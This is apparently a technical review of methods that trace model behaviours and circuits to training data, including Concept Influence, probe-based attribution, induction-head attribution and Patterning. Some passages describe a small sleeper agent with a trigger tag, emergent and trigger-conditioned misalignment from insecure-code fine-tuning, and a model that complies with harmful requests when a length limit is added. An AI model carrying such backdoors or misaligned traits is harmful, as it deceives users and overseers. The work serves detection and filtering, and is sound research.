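*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models and then simplifies the calculation until it needs no gradients. A training example $z$ consists of a prompt $q$ and an answer $y$. Let $J_x$ be the matrix of derivatives of the activations for a test input $x$ with respect to the weights, and $J_z$ the same matrix for the training example. The scores below are signed so that a high score means training on the example should strengthen the concept.

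1. **Concept Influence** uses the full formula, with $g_\theta(z)$ as the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights:
$$-v^\top J_x H^{-1}g_\theta(z).$$
2. **Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix** gives
$$-v^\top J_xJ_z^\top g_a(z),$$
where $g_a(z)$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's activations. This drops the curvature, so the score no longer reflects how strongly the rest of the training data resists a change in each direction.
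3. **Replacing $J_xJ_z^\top$ with the identity matrix** gives $-v^\top g_a(z)$. This drops the connection between the training example and the test input. When training updates only the prediction head, a leopard photograph affects other images in proportion to how similar their representations are. The matrix $J_xJ_z^\top$ plays that role for a whole network, and without it the test input disappears from the score.
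4. **Projection difference** replaces the gradient with a difference between two representations:
$$v^\top[\phi(q,y)-\phi(q,y')],$$
where $y'$ is the model's own answer to the prompt. It assumes that training moves the activations from those of the model's answer towards those of the training answer.
5. **Vector filter** keeps only $v^\top\phi(q,y)$, the projection of the example's activations onto the direction. This drops the comparison with what the model already does. An example can get a high score even if the model would have given almost the same answer without training on it.

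The last three scores rely on increasingly rough substitutions, and the derivation does not bound the resulting error. The usefulness of these scores depends on how well they predict the results of retraining.

### Filtering by concept and retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on the language models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. They used four fine-tuning datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice or faulty solutions to school math problems. Such data can cause emergent misalignment. The directions $v$ came from earlier work on "evil" and sycophantic (excessively flattering) answers.

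They ranked every example, removed the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring ones, fine-tuned the model again, and had another language model rate its answers for the trait. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait. Training only on the top 10 to 20% could make the model more "evil" than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, Qwen's rating was near 1 out of 100 after training on the whole dataset and about ten times as high after training on a selected subset.

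Concept Influence predicted these effects better than ordinary influence functions. The scores that take less compute had mixed results. Projection difference was the best method for sycophancy in Qwen on the opinions and medical datasets, and the vector filter worked well for Llama. But the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples among the mathematics problems, whose subject has little to do with "evil" answers. The insecure code didn't make Llama misaligned, so that combination is little help in judging the methods.

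The speed advantage is large. Scoring 1,000 examples took:

| Method | Seconds | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 | 1 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | about 1 |
| Projection difference | 142 | 8.2 times as fast |
| Vector filter | 57 | 20.4 times as fast |

These times leave out the calculation of the inverse Hessian, which the two slow methods also need, so the full difference is larger. Kowal and colleagues also computed the two slow scores from a model they had already fine-tuned on the data. Projection difference and the vector filter need only the original model, so a developer can use them before fine-tuning.

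The vector filter, which needs the least compute, also did best on real data. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the filter rated safest gave the same benchmark score with an "evil" rating of 0.8. All these ratings are near the bottom of a 100-point scale, so the difference in safety is small, but the filter cut the training data by 95%.

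In another experiment, Kowal and colleagues started from features and looked for the data behind them. They built a tiny sleeper agent and used Bricken and colleagues' method to find dictionary entries that had rotated during fine-tuning. They then ranked training examples by their influence on those entries, without using knowledge of the trigger. The ranking separated the trigger examples from ordinary text well, scoring 0.95 out of 1 for its balance of precision and recall. The trigger was a conspicuous tag, so a subtler change would be a harder test.

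The retraining experiments evaluated the rankings using the models' answers. The results therefore support using $v$ to find influential data, but they do not directly show that the selected examples moved the representation along $v$ by the predicted amount.

### Tracing a behaviour to preference data

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Xiao and Aranguri of the interpretability company Goodfire, studies an unintended effect of fine-tuning in OLMo 2 7B. One stage of the model's training used preference data, in which each prompt has an accepted and a rejected answer, and training makes the accepted one more likely. Before this stage, the model refused a request to spread false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the plain request but usually complied if the prompt added "no more than 50 words".

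Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts that showed this change. For each prompt, they ran the old answer (from before preference training) and the new answer (from after it) through the earlier model, then subtracted the old answer's average activations from the new answer's. The mean of these differences is a direction $b$. They call it a probe, although it is not a trained classifier. Adding $b$ to the earlier model's activations made it comply with harmful requests that contained a formatting instruction, but not with plain ones.

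They represented each training pair by a similar difference, $d=\phi(\text{accepted})-\phi(\text{rejected})$, and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between $d$ and $b$. This resembles projection difference but uses the rejected answer in place of the model's own. In the top-ranked pairs, the prompt was a request for crude or harmful content, the accepted answer complied, and the rejected answer refused.

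To test the ranking, they edited the dataset and repeated the preference training from the earlier checkpoint. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked of the 378,000 pairs reduced harmful answers to 120 real user prompts by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78%, but slightly reduced mathematics performance. The larger effect of swapping is unsurprising, since each swap removes an example of compliance and adds one of refusal.

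With 30,000 pairs removed, the ranking worked better than a gradient-based ranking and one from a language model that rated the answers' toxicity, but both alternatives did better for the smallest deletion. Once the direction was available, scoring the dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the language model.

Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset. Removing all pairs with an answer from the four worst models reduced the behaviour by 84%. The best choice of four models came from comparing each training pair with each of the 150 prompts and keeping the closest match. An average direction can evidently miss data that resemble only some instances of a behaviour.

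This method needs the model from after training to define the behaviour, so it explains a change that has already happened. Goodfire's later work tries to forecast changes. According to Ai2, which develops OLMo, it predicts before a full training run which behaviours preference training will strengthen or suppress. *Where do LLM values come from* notes that it uses labelled sparse-autoencoder features to find what the accepted answers have in common, and that its predictions correlate with the actual changes.

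Filtering has been less successful for ordinary instruction data. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports an experiment in which OLMo-3 7B was fine-tuned on 25,000 examples. The examples were ranked using probes, a language model and variants of Goodfire's method, and targeted removal was compared with random removal. Removing the top-ranked examples mostly failed to eliminate the chosen behaviours, with refusal as the main exception. If many examples each contribute slightly to a behaviour, the model can still learn it from the many that remain after the strongest are removed, so even a correct ranking may be of little use for filtering.

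### Do the top-ranked examples have the right property?

A ranking can look convincing because its top examples resemble the test question. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether influence functions find the examples that actually contain a property the model has learned. Their test had four steps:

1. They split a corpus into sentences that contain a grammatical phenomenon or fact and sentences that do not.
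2. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another without the sentences that contain the property.
3. They kept the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.
4. For each item, they ranked about 5 million training sentences by how much more they supported the correct version than an incorrect one. They then counted how many of the top ten had the property.

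The models used the design of GPT-2, an early language model, and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways of approximating the Hessian. GradSim replaces it with the identity matrix. TrackStar estimates it from how the gradients of different weights vary together. K-FAC approximates each layer's part of it as a combination of two much smaller matrices.

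The table gives results for the largest models. The last column shows the highest share any of the three methods achieved. Guessing would score 50% on the grammar tests and almost nothing on the facts.

| Property | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered data | Top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "there are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Word order in questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
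| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, mixed corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

K-FAC was best for all four grammatical phenomena and TrackStar for facts, while GradSim was consistently the weakest. This suggests that dropping the Hessian makes an influence method less accurate, although these experiments used losses as targets and did not test Concept Influence. A keyword search found the right sentences every time for "himself" and "herself", where the two versions differ in a distinctive word. It matched the best influence method for word order in questions and did worse on everything else.

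Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but its masculine pronoun refers to "boy". For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These probably ranked highly because the method rescales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a short text.

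These sentences may be mistakes or indirect evidence that the model used. Sindlinger and colleagues' test cannot distinguish the two because, unlike Dai and colleagues' work on grammar, it did not involve deleting the sentences and retraining the model.

The results for facts are also less certain because each condition had only one run and the two models saw their data in different orders. In the mixed corpus, only the full model knew 52 of the 601 facts tested. But its accuracy was only 3.7 points higher, or about 22 facts, so the model trained without the deleted sentences must have known about 30 facts that the full model did not. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers, such as "Warsaw" in a question about the Czech capital. Some of the changes in both directions could equally be due to chance. If so, some of the 52 facts did not depend on the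 deleted sentences, and even a perfect influence function would not be expected to rank those sentences first.

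## How selected examples speed, delay or redirect the formation of circuits

Researchers have also used influence functions to find the training text that makes a particular circuit form. When they deleted the most influential text and retrained, the circuit formed later, and when they repeated that text, it formed sooner. The circuit's final strength hardly changed in either case. Other experiments altered the data more thoroughly and either prevented the circuit from forming or led a network to learn a different but equally accurate algorithm.

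### A circuit that copies

Suppose a language model has read "Ada Lovelace met Charles Babbage, and Ada", with each word as one token. It can predict "Lovelace" by copying what followed "Ada" the first time. Two attention heads in different layers form a circuit that does this in three steps:

1. At the position of "Lovelace", a previous-token head in an early layer records that the preceding token was "Ada".
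2. At the second "Ada", an induction head in a later layer attends to the position with that record.
3. The induction head copies the token at that position, which makes "Lovelace" a more likely next token.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by this behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, which a model can predict only by copying. A common measure is the prefix-matching score. The experimenter repeats a sequence of $s$ random tokens and averages a head's attention from each token in the second copy to the token that came next in the first copy:

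$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1}A_{s+i,\,i+1},$$

where $A_{j,k}$ is the attention from position $j$ to position $k$. A score of 1 means that the head always attends to the right place, although it may not go on to copy the token.

Induction heads form abruptly. In the models from the 2022 study, they appeared after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, according to Barez and colleagues. In the same period, the models became much better at in-context learning (using earlier text in the prompt to predict what comes later). The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. Removing an induction head from a finished model shows only that the finished model depends on it. A stronger test is to change when the heads form and see whether in-context learning changes too.

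The 2022 study did this by changing the architecture so that the circuit could form in a single layer. Changing the data doesn't require changing the architecture, but according to *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), most earlier attempts to make such circuits form sooner either trained only on synthetic tasks or changed the model or its objective.

### Tracing an induction head to its training text

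In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen and colleagues adapt the influence formula to a single attention head $h$. Their target $f_h$ measures how much the head raises the score of the correct token on repeated random sequences, and the calculation uses only the head's own weights $\theta_h$:

$$I_h(z)=-\nabla_{\theta_h}f_h^\top H_h^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_h}\ell(z).$$

Here $\ell(z)$ is the loss on training sequence $z$, and $H_h$ is an approximate Hessian for the head's weights. If the score is positive, giving $z$ more weight should strengthen the head.

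Using one head's weights takes much less compute, but it leaves out indirect effects. An induction head depends on a previous-token head, so text that improved only the previous-token head could get a low score even though it helped the circuit.

Chen and colleagues tested the rankings on the four smallest models in Pythia, a family of language models with public training data. The four range from 14 to 160 million parameters. For the smallest, they scored all 1,024,000 sequences from training steps 1,000 to 1,999, when its strongest induction head forms, and selected the top 100,000. They also selected about a tenth of the sequences for each of the other models. They then retrained each model with the original seed and data order, either masking the gradients of the selected sequences or inserting extra copies of them.

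Masking the selected sequences delayed or weakened the head during this period, and inserting copies of them made it form sooner. Masking or inserting the same number of random sequences had little effect. These results also held for previous-token heads.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether a simpler property of the text could explain the result. They inserted sequences that matched the selected ones in repeated token pairs and triples, subject area and unpredictability, but the sequences chosen by influence still had the largest effect. A ranking based only on where the head attends also did worse than one based on what it copies.

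The highest-ranked sequences were full of repetition. They included XML files, mathematics written in LaTeX, program code, database records and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". One XML file listed the colour settings of a computer terminal in nearly identical blocks. A model can predict most of such a file by copying from the previous block, which fits what induction heads do. A developer who removes apparently useless text could therefore slow the formation of a useful circuit.

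Chen and colleagues identified these types by reading examples, so their results don't show what share of the total influence comes from LaTeX or XML. In OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, the top sequences had looser kinds of repetition, such as lists of similar search queries and tables of monthly figures. Retraining models of that size was too expensive, so nobody has confirmed that those sequences matter.

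Text selected for one induction head also affected the others. In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads mostly strengthened or weakened together. In the 160-million-parameter model, some weakened while others strengthened, and one lost 0.26 of its induction score. An experimenter who tracked only that head might conclude that the model had lost the circuit, even though other heads may have taken over its function.

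### Delaying a circuit and preventing it

Induction scores eventually reached similar levels whether Chen and colleagues deleted or repeated the influential text. The most influential tenth of sequences accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. If influence accumulates, deleting half of it would make the induction head take roughly twice as long to form, but the head would still form.

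Two further tests support this explanation. When Chen and colleagues masked a random 95% of sequences while the head was forming, the induction score still rose noticeably. They also replaced the influential sequences from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later in training. These also worked, so the head's sudden appearance does not depend on a special batch arriving at the right moment.

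The 95% test shows that induction heads can form from far less data, but not that they can form without repeated text. A random 5% of the data has about the same mix of text as the whole, including a similar share of repetition.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, came much closer to testing that. They trained a billion-parameter model from scratch and masked the loss on every token that an induction head could predict because it completed a pair seen earlier in the same context. This removed 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens as prediction targets, but the model still read them as context.

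After 5,000 steps, an ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, while the model trained without copyable targets scored 13.3%. A model trained with equally many randomly chosen tokens masked scored 93.5%, so the drop was caused by which tokens were masked, not how many.

The effect remained at the end of training, after 19,900 steps, when the model's accuracy was 66% below the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Six of its ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the correct token.

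Some copying could survive because the mask missed a few repetitions, such as "National" with and without a space before it, which are different tokens with similar meanings. A stricter mask that also covered such near-matches, 52.5% of all tokens, lowered the final accuracy by 89%.

Random starting weights may account for some of the remaining attention pattern. Şahin and colleagues took an early layer's output, which included information about previous tokens, from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. This raised the untrained model's highest prefix-matching score from 0.076 to 0.122, so a few heads are slightly biased towards this pattern before training.

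The effect of an example also depends on when a model trains on it. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network that learns to separate animals from plants before mammals from birds. At first, giving more weight to the dog example helped the network learn about sparrows, because both are animals. Later, the extra weight hindered learning about sparrows, because the network had to tell mammals from birds. An influence score from one checkpoint can therefore have the wrong sign for another stage of training.

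### What happened to in-context learning

Chen and colleagues also tracked in-context learning during their retraining runs by subtracting the average loss on the first 50 tokens of a text from the loss on the 500th. The more a model benefits from earlier text, the more negative this difference becomes. Deleting the influential text weakened in-context learning by this measure, and repeating the text strengthened it, in step with the strength of the induction heads.

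They describe this as direct causal evidence that induction heads underlie in-context learning, but acknowledge that something else could explain both changes. For example, repetitive text might train other heads that use context. The result also depends on what the score measures.

Much of the benefit a model gets from earlier text comes from copying it. Using a similar score, Şahin and colleagues found that the ordinary model's sudden improvement disappeared when they left out tokens that an induction head could predict. They also tested their models on 34 tasks where the answer has to come from the model's own knowledge. For example, after "Greece: Athens, Egypt: Cairo, Japan:" the model should produce "Tokyo".

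The ordinary model averaged 20.6% on these tasks, and the model trained without copyable targets averaged 19.5%. Some prompts contained the correct answer in an earlier example, where a model could copy it. When Şahin and colleagues excluded those prompts, the ordinary model scored 15.1% and the model trained without copyable targets scored 22.1%. Each main result comes from one training run, but two more seeds and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

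Together, the two studies support a causal link between induction heads and copying from context. The link to in-context learning in general is much weaker, since the model kept most of this ability when it had few working induction heads.

### Making text that speeds up induction heads

If repetition matters more than subject matter, a developer could write artificial text to speed up the circuit. Chen and colleagues gave the 2,000 most influential sequences for the smallest Pythia model to DeepSeek-V3, another language model, which extracted about 900 distinct patterns and wrote programs to generate new text from them. They added the new text shortly before or during the period in which the heads form and measured the induction score at the end of that period:

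| Model size | Ordinary data | With synthetic text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |

The largest model improved more with patterns from the smallest model than with its own patterns, which raised its score only to 0.521. If this holds for bigger models, developers could search for useful patterns in a small, cheap one.

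Synthetic text worked better than natural text with up to 50,000 added sequences but worse with 100,000, probably because the generated patterns had become too repetitive. The added text did not measurably harm language modelling or factual knowledge. Chen and colleagues measured the scores while the heads were still forming, so the increases may mean only that the heads formed sooner.

Forming a circuit early may give a model little advantage by the end of training. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) compares models trained from scratch with models that inherit most of their weights from a network already trained on other data. Models that inherited weights trained on English formed induction heads sooner, and their advantage in predicting text peaked at about 30%. It then shrank to about 4% as the models trained from scratch formed their own induction heads. Inheriting weights trained on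 artificial bracket sequences also gave an early advantage, of about 15%, but didn't make induction heads form any sooner. Faster early learning is therefore not a reliable sign that an intervention has sped up the formation of this circuit.

### From ranking examples to solving for weights

Ranking examples by their influence on one head does not control what else changes in the model. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) calculate how much weight to give each kind of example to produce a chosen change in several internal quantities at once.

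The method starts from susceptibilities. Let $\mu$ be an internal quantity of the model and $h$ the size of a small shift of the training data towards a particular example. The susceptibility $\chi$ is the rate at which $\mu$ changes with $h$, up to a constant factor.

Wang and Murfet calculate $\mu$ by averaging over many settings of the weights near the trained ones, counting those with lower loss more heavily. This weighting is a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over models given the data. For an attention head, $\mu$ is the average rise in loss when only that head's weights vary. It is larger when most changes to the head would hurt the model's predictions.

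This definition makes the susceptibility measurable without retraining. If $\phi$ is the quantity for one setting of the weights, so that $\mu$ is its average, then for example $z$

$$\chi_z=-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\;\ell_z-L),$$

where $\ell_z$ is the loss on the example and $L$ the average loss on the training data. Giving $z$ more weight makes settings with a high loss on $z$ less probable. If $\phi$ is usually high in those settings, its average falls, so the susceptibility is negative. If $\phi$ and the loss on $z$ are unrelated, the average stays the same. To estimate the covariance, Wang and Murfet start from the trained weights, take many small training steps with random noise added, and record both values along the way.

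For several quantities and many examples, the susceptibilities form a matrix, and a small change in the data has the effect

$$d\mu=\chi\,dh.$$

A two-by-two case with invented numbers shows how to use this equation in reverse. Let $\mu_1$ describe an induction circuit and $\mu_2$ a circuit that closes brackets, and let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the changes in the weight of XML files and program code. Suppose that

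$$\begin{pmatrix}d\mu_1\\ d\mu_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}dh_1\\ dh_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The aim is to raise $\mu_1$ by 0.1 without changing $\mu_2$. Giving XML 5% more weight would raise $\mu_1$ by 0.1, but it would also raise $\mu_2$ by 0.05. Inverting the matrix gives the right combination:

$$\begin{pmatrix}dh_1\\ dh_2\end{pmatrix}=\frac15\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.06\\-0.02\end{pmatrix}.$$

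The developer should give XML 6% more weight and code 2% less.

Real datasets have far more examples than there are quantities to control, so many combinations would work and the matrix has no ordinary inverse. Wang and Murfet use the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse $\chi^\dagger$, which picks the smallest change in the data:

$$dh=\chi^\dagger d\mu.$$

For example, if LaTeX and XML files had exactly the same effects, the pseudoinverse would give each type 3% more weight instead of giving one type 6% more.

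The calculated changes can also be too large for a first-order theory. If the second row of the matrix were 2 and 1.1, the two kinds of data would affect both circuits in nearly the same way. Raising $\mu_1$ alone by 0.1 would then require putting 55% more weight on XML and removing all program code.

### Turning the induction circuit up and down

Wang and Murfet first tried this on a language model with 3 million parameters, two layers and eight attention heads per layer. Its susceptibility matrix has a row for each head and a column for each token in its context. The second-strongest pattern in the matrix links the heads of the induction circuit to tokens that complete a repeated pair. In one scientific abstract, these tokens were mostly later mentions of rare biological terms.

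When the target is this pattern in the heads, the pseudoinverse gives a simple answer, which is to reweight tokens according to the matching pattern in the data. Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on the most strongly linked tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each setting:

- With a weight of 0, induction heads almost completely failed to form.
- With a weight of 1, which is ordinary training, models usually had one induction head and sometimes two.
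- With weights of 2 and 4, induction heads formed sooner and had higher prefix-matching scores. Models with a weight of 4 often had three.

The models trained for about 20,000 steps, well past when the circuit normally forms, so the zero-weight result is more than a short delay. It resembles what Şahin and colleagues found when they masked copyable tokens in a much larger model. Both experiments removed all the identifiable evidence for copying, whereas Chen and colleagues removed only the most influential tenth of sequences.

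Wang and Murfet did not include a run with equally many random tokens masked, but the random control in Şahin and colleagues' experiment suggests that such masking would have made little difference. Setting the weight to 0 also changed how the heads responded to numbers and parts of words, and it gave the highest loss on ordinary text. Ordinary training gave the lowest loss, so a stronger induction circuit did not make the model better overall.

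Calculating susceptibilities to choose tokens for this circuit took more computation than necessary, since Şahin and colleagues found suitable ones with a simple rule about repeated pairs. Susceptibilities would be more useful for a circuit whose relevant data nobody can describe in advance.

### Choosing between two equally accurate algorithms

Wang and Murfet's other main experiment changes which algorithm a network learns. Small transformers classify sequences of up to 40 brackets as correctly nested or not. Two rules give the right answer on every training example:

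- Nested accepts a sequence only if every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one.
- Equal-Count accepts any sequence with as many opening as closing brackets.

The Nested and Equal-Count rules both accept "(())" and reject "((()". They give different answers for "))((", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so the training data exclude such sequences. Earlier work by Li and colleagues, whose models Wang and Murfet reuse, found that some networks learn one rule and some the other, depending partly on the random seed. When tested on the excluded sequences, a network that uses Nested scores near 100%, and one that uses Equal-Count scores near zero.

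According to singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function, the posterior favours the simpler of two solutions with equal loss. The measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient $\lambda$, which is lower when more of the nearby settings work almost as well. For $n$ training examples, the odds in favour of solution A over solution B are roughly

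$$n^{\lambda_B-\lambda_A}.$$

With 10,000 examples, a difference of 0.5 would make A about 100 times as probable as B.

To favour one algorithm, an experimenter can therefore add examples that raise the other's coefficient. Under simplifying assumptions, the pseudoinverse gives each example a weight proportional to the difference between its susceptibilities for the two solutions. Wang and Murfet calculated these for 1,024 examples, using three networks close to each solution, and found two recognisable types with large differences. They generated more of each:

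- "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". They should make Nested more complex.
- "Almost equal" sequences have two brackets too many of one kind and, at most points, more closing than opening brackets so far. They should make Equal-Count more complex.

They replaced some of the incorrectly nested sequences in the 200,000 training examples with one of these types and trained 100 networks on each version:

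| Training data | Average accuracy on the excluded sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

Adding more "almost nested" sequences led all 100 networks to learn Equal-Count, while adding more "almost equal" sequences led more networks to learn Nested. Both rules classify every added sequence correctly, so a developer who only checked the labels against the intended rule would not suspect either change.

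The networks shifted in the intended direction, but for a different reason than the theory gave. As expected, "almost nested" sequences raised the complexity of Nested and barely affected Equal-Count. But "almost equal" sequences, which were expected to raise the complexity of Equal-Count, lowered the complexity of both, and of Nested more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in data was too large for a linear approximation.

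The size of the shift also depended on how common the added type already was. "Almost nested" sequences, which are rare in the original data, had the larger effect, even though Wang and Murfet added only about half as many of them.

### How the two methods compare

Both methods estimate how data affect something inside a model, but they differ in what they calculate and how far experiments have tested them:

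| | Mechanistic Data Attribution | Patterning |
|---|---|---|
| Target | How well one head copies | Several averages over nearby weights |
| Estimate | Gradients and an approximate inverse Hessian | Covariances over sampled weights |
| Change to the data | Deletes or repeats top-ranked sequences | Gives each token or example a weight |
| Largest model retrained to change a circuit | 160 million parameters | 3 million parameters |
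| Cost | 11.6 GPU-hours for a 14-million-parameter model, 384 for one with 7 billion | About 500 times the cost of training the 3-million-parameter model |

Mechanistic Data Attribution takes much less compute to find text that affects a known head, and it has better controls. Patterning is better suited to changing one structure without changing another. In principle, Patterning can also run at any point in training because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the covariance remains well defined at unfinished checkpoints, where ordinary influence functions become unstable. Chen and colleagues worked with such checkpoints, so their evidence for the rankings comes from retraining and not from the theory.

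The methods also require researchers to know a lot about the circuit already. Chen and colleagues needed a test of copying before they could rank any text. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* criticises their method for working best on circuits that researchers already understand well. Researchers do not know in advance which circuits underlie behaviours such as sycophancy or misinformation. In the bracket task, Wang and Murfet already had networks that used each algorithm and could compare them.

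Patterning also assumes that its equations, which describe the Bayesian posterior, apply to a single network trained by gradient descent. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that this link is a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support. Their retraining results add to that support, but the unexpected effect of "almost equal" sequences shows that a correct prediction about training does not confirm every step of the theory.

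### Reweighting data for a larger model

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) retrained a reward model with 9 billion parameters in *Patterning in Practice*, the first use of patterning on a larger model. A reward model learns from pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer, and developers use its scores to train other models. Reward models often give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers, even when those answers are wrong.

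Wang and colleagues used a benchmark that separates cases where style points towards the correct answer from cases where it points away from it. They calculated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the loss on each group, then reweighted the pairs to reduce the model's reliance on style. Over five seeds, average accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% where style was misleading, fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where it was helpful, and barely changed overall.

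The weights also helped Wang and colleagues find out why the new model had become much worse at preferring helpful answers to unnecessary refusals. Its accuracy in one group of tests had fallen by 44.1 points. They found that the method had given much less weight to 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer was preferred to a short refusal. Restoring the normal weight of these pairs reduced the drop to 13.3 points without reducing the improvement elsewhere.

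Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours, but the same weights worked almost as well, or better, in related models with 2 and 27 billion parameters. The weights had much less effect in a Llama model, where accuracy on misleading cases rose by only 2.8 points.

The changes were again too large for the linear theory. About 5% of pairs received negative weights, so Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs. They used the theory only to guide the direction of the intervention and chose its strength by trial. They also targeted losses on a benchmark rather than circuits. The experiment shows that reweighting by susceptibility can change a large model's behaviour, but nobody has yet shown that it can select a particular circuit in a model of that size.

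## How changes to fine-tuning data move a model's internal directions

Fine-tuning a language model on a small, narrow dataset can change its behaviour on subjects that are not in the data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (*Nature*, January 2026) fine-tuned models to write code with security holes and found that the models then misbehaved across a broad range of subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) add, in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, that when the training data contained insecure code only alongside a trigger, the misalignment appeared only when the trigger was present.

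Insecure code contains no advice about health or money, so the broader behaviour probably draws on something the model learned earlier. Pretraining may have given the model internal directions for traits such as malice, and fine-tuning may then move its activations along them.

### How to extract a trait direction

Chen, Arditi and colleagues gave the usual method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a direction for a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to extract one:

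1. Write two opposite instructions, one that tells the model to show the trait and one that tells it not to.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both instructions.
3. Have another language model rate every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard the answers that fail either test.
4. At a chosen layer, average the activations over the remaining answers of each kind, and subtract one average from the other:

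$$v=\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}.$$

The method needs only a description of the trait, not a labelled dataset. $\Delta$ is the fine-tuned model's average activations minus the original model's on the same inputs.

The projection of $\Delta$ onto $v$ measures how far fine-tuning moved the model along the trait direction, and the cosine between $\Delta$ and $v$ measures that distance as a fraction of the model's total movement. Suppose that $v=(2,0)$ and $\Delta=(0.3,0.4)$. The projection is 0.3, or 15% of the length of $v$. Since $\Delta$ has length 0.5, the cosine is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If fine-tuning had also moved the activations far in a third, perpendicular direction, the cosine would be lower but the projection would be the same.

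### Directions that form early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B. A model at this stage doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex who had the trait and let the model continue the text. They then tested each direction by steering the model with it.

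Directions that could steer the model appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist earlier, because the method for finding them fails until the model can write coherent text. Steering towards "evil" was close to its full strength after about 12 billion tokens, whereas steering towards humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

Directions from early checkpoints could also steer the chat model after instruction fine-tuning and preference training. Preference training made the model express traits such as "evil" less, but it did not erase the directions. A chat model therefore already has a usable direction for malice before a developer fine-tunes it on malicious answers.

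The directions did change, however, and the earliest had a cosine of only about 0.3 with their final versions. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near zero, so the early and final directions are related, but most of the refinement came later. Steering also had a limited effect. In tests on the pretrained model, directions extracted from different kinds of text raised its average "evil" rating from 1.6 to between about 11 and 14 out of 100.

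The results partly held for Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Its directions worked from the first available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. But "evil" directions taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on its chat version, so some early directions don't stay useful after later training.

### Whether the shift tracks the trait

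Finding a direction in a model before fine-tuning doesn't show that fine-tuning uses it. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for a connection by fine-tuning models on answers to health questions. One dataset contained answers GPT-5 wrote when instructed to be evil, and the other contained answers that were incorrect but not openly malicious.

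Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on malicious answers moved its activations further along the "evil" direction, and its new answers showed more of the trait. Su and colleagues then trained a version that gave malicious answers only after a trigger phrase. Both the projection onto the "evil" direction and the trait rating rose sharply when the phrase was present and otherwise stayed near their original levels.

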